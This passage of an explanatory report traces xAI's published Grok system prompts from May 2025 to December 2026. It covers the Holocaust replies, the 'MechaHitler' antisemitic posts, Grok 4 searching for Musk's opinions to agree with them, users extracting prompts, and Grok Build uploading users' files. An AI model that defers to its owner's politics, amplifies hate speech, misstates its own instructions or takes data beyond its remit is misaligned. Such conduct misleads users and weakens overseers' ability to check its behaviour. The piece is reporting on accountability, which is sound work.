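Some accounts attributed the first explanation to xAI. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* states that xAI blamed the Holocaust reply on the unauthorized change, but the known quotations all come from Grok. xAI's statement mentions one political topic and does not refer to the Holocaust. On 19 May The Decoder reported that the company had not clarified whether the two were connected. By Friday Grok could find both xAI's statement and complaints about its Holocaust answer on X, and a language model can easily merge two such stories.

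Grok's explanation may still be right. The Decoder thought the Holocaust reply might be a side effect of the edit, since the instruction Grok had recited to Tufekci was to distrust mainstream accounts and call for more primary data. The Holocaust reply follows the same pattern. But nobody has confirmed that the recited instruction is genuine, and Grok had apparently stopped volunteering remarks about South Africa by Thursday.

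xAI's approved instructions could also have produced the reply. Among the prompts that the company published that Thursday were the lines "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." The New York Times found other answers in the same spirit. Grok put the likelihood that the 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump was at least partly staged at 60 to 70 percent. Asked for a biography of the actor Timothée Chalamet, it warned that mainstream sources on his career "often push narratives that may not reflect the full truth". The newspaper thought that answers of this kind showed Grok working as intended. If the same instruction led Grok to doubt the Holocaust figures, then no rogue employee was needed, and the fault lay in wording that xAI itself had approved. By 21 May, according to The Decoder, Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream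 academic sources.

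## What became of the promises, May 2025 to December 2026

xAI kept the first of its promises at once. On Thursday 15 May 2025 it opened grok-prompts, a public repository of files on GitHub. A Chinese guide for developers, Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), lists what the first release covered: the Grok chat assistant, its DeepSearch research feature, the "Grok Explain" button under posts on X, and the @grok bot.

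The @grok bot's prompt contained the instruction to be "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority and media, which may have caused the Holocaust reply. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, techyes' copy of an article from The Verge, also quotes the release's prompt for the Explain button, which asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". ("Based" is online slang, popular on the right, for holding an opinion no matter who objects.) The prompt for Anthropic's Claude, by comparison, emphasized the user's wellbeing. The first release therefore gave readers direct evidence that xAI had chosen a slant.

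Anthropic published its system prompts before xAI did. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic released Claude's full prompt once in March 2024 and has published the prompts for its website and apps since August 2024. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) was therefore wrong to report that no frontier AI company had published such prompts before. Anthropic's published prompts are also incomplete, since they leave out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

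xAI's choice of GitHub did have one advantage. GitHub keeps every earlier version of a file and highlights the differences, which gave DiResta the history of changes she had asked for. Anthropic posts its prompts on an ordinary web page, and Willison had to convert that page into an imitation GitHub history to browse the changes in the same way.

### What a published prompt cannot show

The files on GitHub are copies, and in 2025 someone at xAI had to upload each new version by hand, so readers had to trust that the public text matched the prompt in use. They could ask Grok to print its prompt and compare the two, but that check is less reliable than it sounds.

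In July 2025, a subscriber to the $300-a-month version of Grok reported that it refused to show its instructions, but another user got it to print some. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* first treats the refusal as a deliberate block, then suggests it might be a display fault. Willison finally noted that the printed text might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which the chatbot could have found by searching the web, and concluded that nobody outside xAI could tell. Publishing a prompt can make it harder to check a chatbot's real instructions, because a chatbot with web access can quote the public copy whatever those instructions are.

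The files are also templates, as SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* explains. xAI's software fills them in for each conversation, and some lines appear only under certain conditions, such as when Grok has web search or a memory of earlier chats. A reader can see the conditions but not which ones apply to a given reply.

The repository also did not cover every product. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website exposed the instructions for a set of characters, including a "crazy conspiracist" who spends his time on far-right video channels. The Future of Life Institute's list of the repository's contents that November includes none of these characters.

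Fine-tuning is a bigger gap. In May The Decoder returned to the softened answers about Musk and Trump that it had found in April. Because xAI had removed the February instruction and said the prompt had not changed, the outlet suspected fine-tuning or an adjustment to the model's word probabilities. It had noticed the same caution on other subjects, such as when Grok wrote that the threat from climate change "depends on perspective and priorities".

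The softer answers were probably not left over from February, because Grok was still naming Musk plainly in early March. A complete public prompt would have shown whether a reworded instruction caused them, but not whether the model or its search results had changed.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

The repository's first serious test came that summer. In June Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier, a claim several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Czopek reports that over the weekend of 4 July xAI changed the public prompt to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. xAI also added a line telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

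Outsiders quickly noticed the new wording. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quoted both lines on the morning of 8 July, some hours before xAI took the bot offline. It also quoted Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's abilities and dangers, who considered the wording more aggressive than the May version. xAI had said that publishing the prompts would allow this kind of outside scrutiny.

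That day the @grok bot praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It also paused the bot's replies that evening. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic material from its training data. On 10 July, Willison also guessed that the newly published lines had caused the behavior.

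xAI blamed different lines. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces its explanation, posted late on Friday 11 July. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of "deprecated", or retired, instructions. xAI said it had found the culprits through ablation, which means removing parts of a system and checking whether the fault goes away. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". A second told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its values and repeat the hate speech already in a thread.

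Willison searched the repository's history and did not find the line about giving offence in any version. He said the lines xAI blamed were different from the published ones. If xAI's explanation is right, the bot ran for 16 hours on instructions that readers of the repository could not have seen, and people who had studied the public prompt were blaming the wrong sentences.

xAI may have uploaded the wrong text by mistake rather than to conceal anything. xAI said its staff did not expect the retired lines to be in use, so they could have uploaded the prompt they believed was running. Willison called the manual process "clearly not adequate for the job" and proposed connecting the repository to xAI's systems so that it would update automatically whenever a new prompt went into service.

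The retired lines may not have been the whole cause. Only xAI could run the ablations, and it published its conclusions without the experiments. Willison quotes Ian Bicking, who thought it "very credulous" to blame a prompt at all, because a small edit does not push other companies' models into Nazism. Willison replied that even if the prompt did trigger Grok's behavior, xAI must have been much less careful about safety than its competitors when it built the model. In that case, part of the cause lay in the training, which the repository did not cover.

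### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 in the same week, and users soon found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison reproduced this by asking whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanding a one-word answer. As The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) recounts, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited them in its reasoning. A question about the best type of mango produced no such search. Asking whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, brought a longer answer with a range of sources.

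The news agency AFP ran its own tests and found that Grok consulted Musk's views on certain questions but not on most. In an exchange about New York's mayoral election, Grok wrote that the Democratic candidate's proposed $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision".

Grok 4's prompt did not tell it to search for Musk's views. Willison thought the model inferred that those views were a suitable guide because xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, saying the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what the company or Musk had said so that it could agree with them. If so, a chatbot can favour its owner's politics even when nobody has told it to or wants it to.

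xAI handled this case much more openly than the antisemitic posts. Willison (2025) linked to the edit on GitHub, which told Grok that its answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A second edit told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, since a search for its surname had turned up the "MechaHitler" joke. Anyone could read the exact wording and test whether it worked. But a comment in the prompt added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", and nobody would be able to read that fix on GitHub.

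### The New York Times analysis

In September 2025 The New York Times published an analysis of how xAI's edits had changed Grok's politics. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, which lets other software send questions directly to the model. Each time, they placed a different historical system prompt ahead of the questions. If only the prompt changes and the model stays the same, a difference in the answers must come from the prompt or from chance. The newspaper examined thousands of answers, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). With that many answers, chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern.

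By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder describes Grok as "still" leaning left on those issues, but the Times, as quoted by FlowingData, clearly says that the answers had moved.

Grok's answer to a question about political violence changed with its prompt. Under the prompt of 16 May, it declined to say, without "neutral statistics", whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the July prompt with the "politically incorrect" line, it answered that data associated the left with more violent incidents. On 8 July it said there were potentially infinite genders, and three days later it called that idea "subjective fluff". On 15 July xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed "politically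 incorrect" answers, so the direction of its edits changed even within one month.

Here & Now reports that when a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilization, it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk was displeased and promised to "fix that by morning". The new answer was low fertility rates, one of his favourite causes.

The analysis provides much stronger evidence of operator-driven bias than the events of May did. After the "white genocide" replies, critics could show only that the edit suited Musk's opinions. In this case, Musk complained in public and promised a change, xAI edited the prompt through its normal process, and the answers moved towards his view. This weakens xAI's suggestion that such steering was not how the company operated, though it does not identify who made the edit in May. xAI could fairly reply that a general instruction to distrust the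 media is different from an order to endorse one claim about South Africa.

The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Most of the slant on these 41 questions therefore seems to have come from the prompt, and training seems to have mattered less than The Decoder suspected in the spring. The answers that moved left, which xAI presumably did not intend, suggest that a prompt is also an imprecise way to control a model's answers.

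This was probably the most useful thing anyone did with xAI's openness. The earliest prompt from the test that The Decoder mentions dates from 16 May, just after the repository opened, so the newspaper very likely used the published files. If so, its results leave out anything xAI never published, including the retired lines that ran on 7 and 8 July.

### No known updates after November 2025

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. By then the repository covered Grok 4, Grok 3, the Explain button and the @grok bot, and included text xAI inserted before outside developers' prompts. Of the eight companies the institute compared, only xAI and Anthropic published the prompts of their leading chatbots.

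The updates stopped that same month. By September 2026 the company's GitHub page carried the name SpaceXAI, and it listed the repository's last change as 18 November 2025. Other projects on the page had changed as recently as 10 September 2026. The public's 66 comments and 27 proposed edits on the prompts were still open. SourcePulse, which tracks the health of software projects, had already rated the repository inactive in the spring. As of December 2026, nobody has reported a later update.

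xAI went on releasing models during this time, up to Grok 4.7 on 21 September 2026. Its announcement, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), covers prices, test scores and safeguards and does not mention published prompts. A new model does not always need a new prompt, and xAI launched this one for programmers and not on X, so the release alone doesn't prove that the public text is out of date. But xAI changed Grok's instructions several times in July 2025 alone, and it is hard to believe that it then left them untouched for ten months. Willison seems to have reached the same conclusion. In April 2026 he called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its chat products.

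xAI did publish some other prompts in July 2026, after another embarrassment. Users of Grok Build, its tool for programmers, discovered that it could upload the whole folder in which they ran it to the company's cloud storage. One person reported losing control of passwords, documents and family photos in this way. xAI disabled the feature, promised to delete the data and released the tool's entire code, in which Willison found the system prompts. The code arrived as a single upload with no earlier history, and it does not include the instructions for the @grok bot.

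xAI kept publishing after the antisemitic posts and the Times analysis, although DiResta had feared that its openness would end as soon as it embarrassed Musk. When xAI did stop, it gave no public reason.

### Code review, monitoring and the European code

Outsiders have much less evidence about the other two promises. xAI is not known to have described its "additional checks" on prompt edits or to have let anyone inspect them. Its July explanation blamed an update to an "upstream code path", meaning a part of the software that acts before the model sees the text, rather than a rogue employee. It did not mention whether a second person had approved the change. Even if everyone obeyed a rule that covers only edits to the prompt file, such an update could go unchecked.

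The same episode is the best available evidence on whether xAI kept its May promise of round-the-clock monitoring. The faulty update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific. xAI wrote that it noticed bad replies the next morning and began to investigate immediately, but the bot stayed online until about 3 p.m. A 24-hour team should have been able to stop it sooner. There may have been little to see overnight, since the trouble peaked later in the day. But hours passed between the company's first suspicion and the shutdown, which suggests that any such team either misjudged the problem or could not switch off the bot itself.

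xAI's overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, fell from D to F, with an F for governance and accountability and a D for sharing information. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh. The grades combine dozens of measures, most of which have nothing to do with prompts, so they are only indirect evidence of whether xAI kept its promises of May 2025.

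The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also covers system prompts. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a report on each model the chapter covers. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the report must include the system prompt and explain which principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. xAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign this chapter, though it objected to other parts of the code. But the report goes to the EU's AI Office, not the public, so xAI can meet this requirement without updating the repository.
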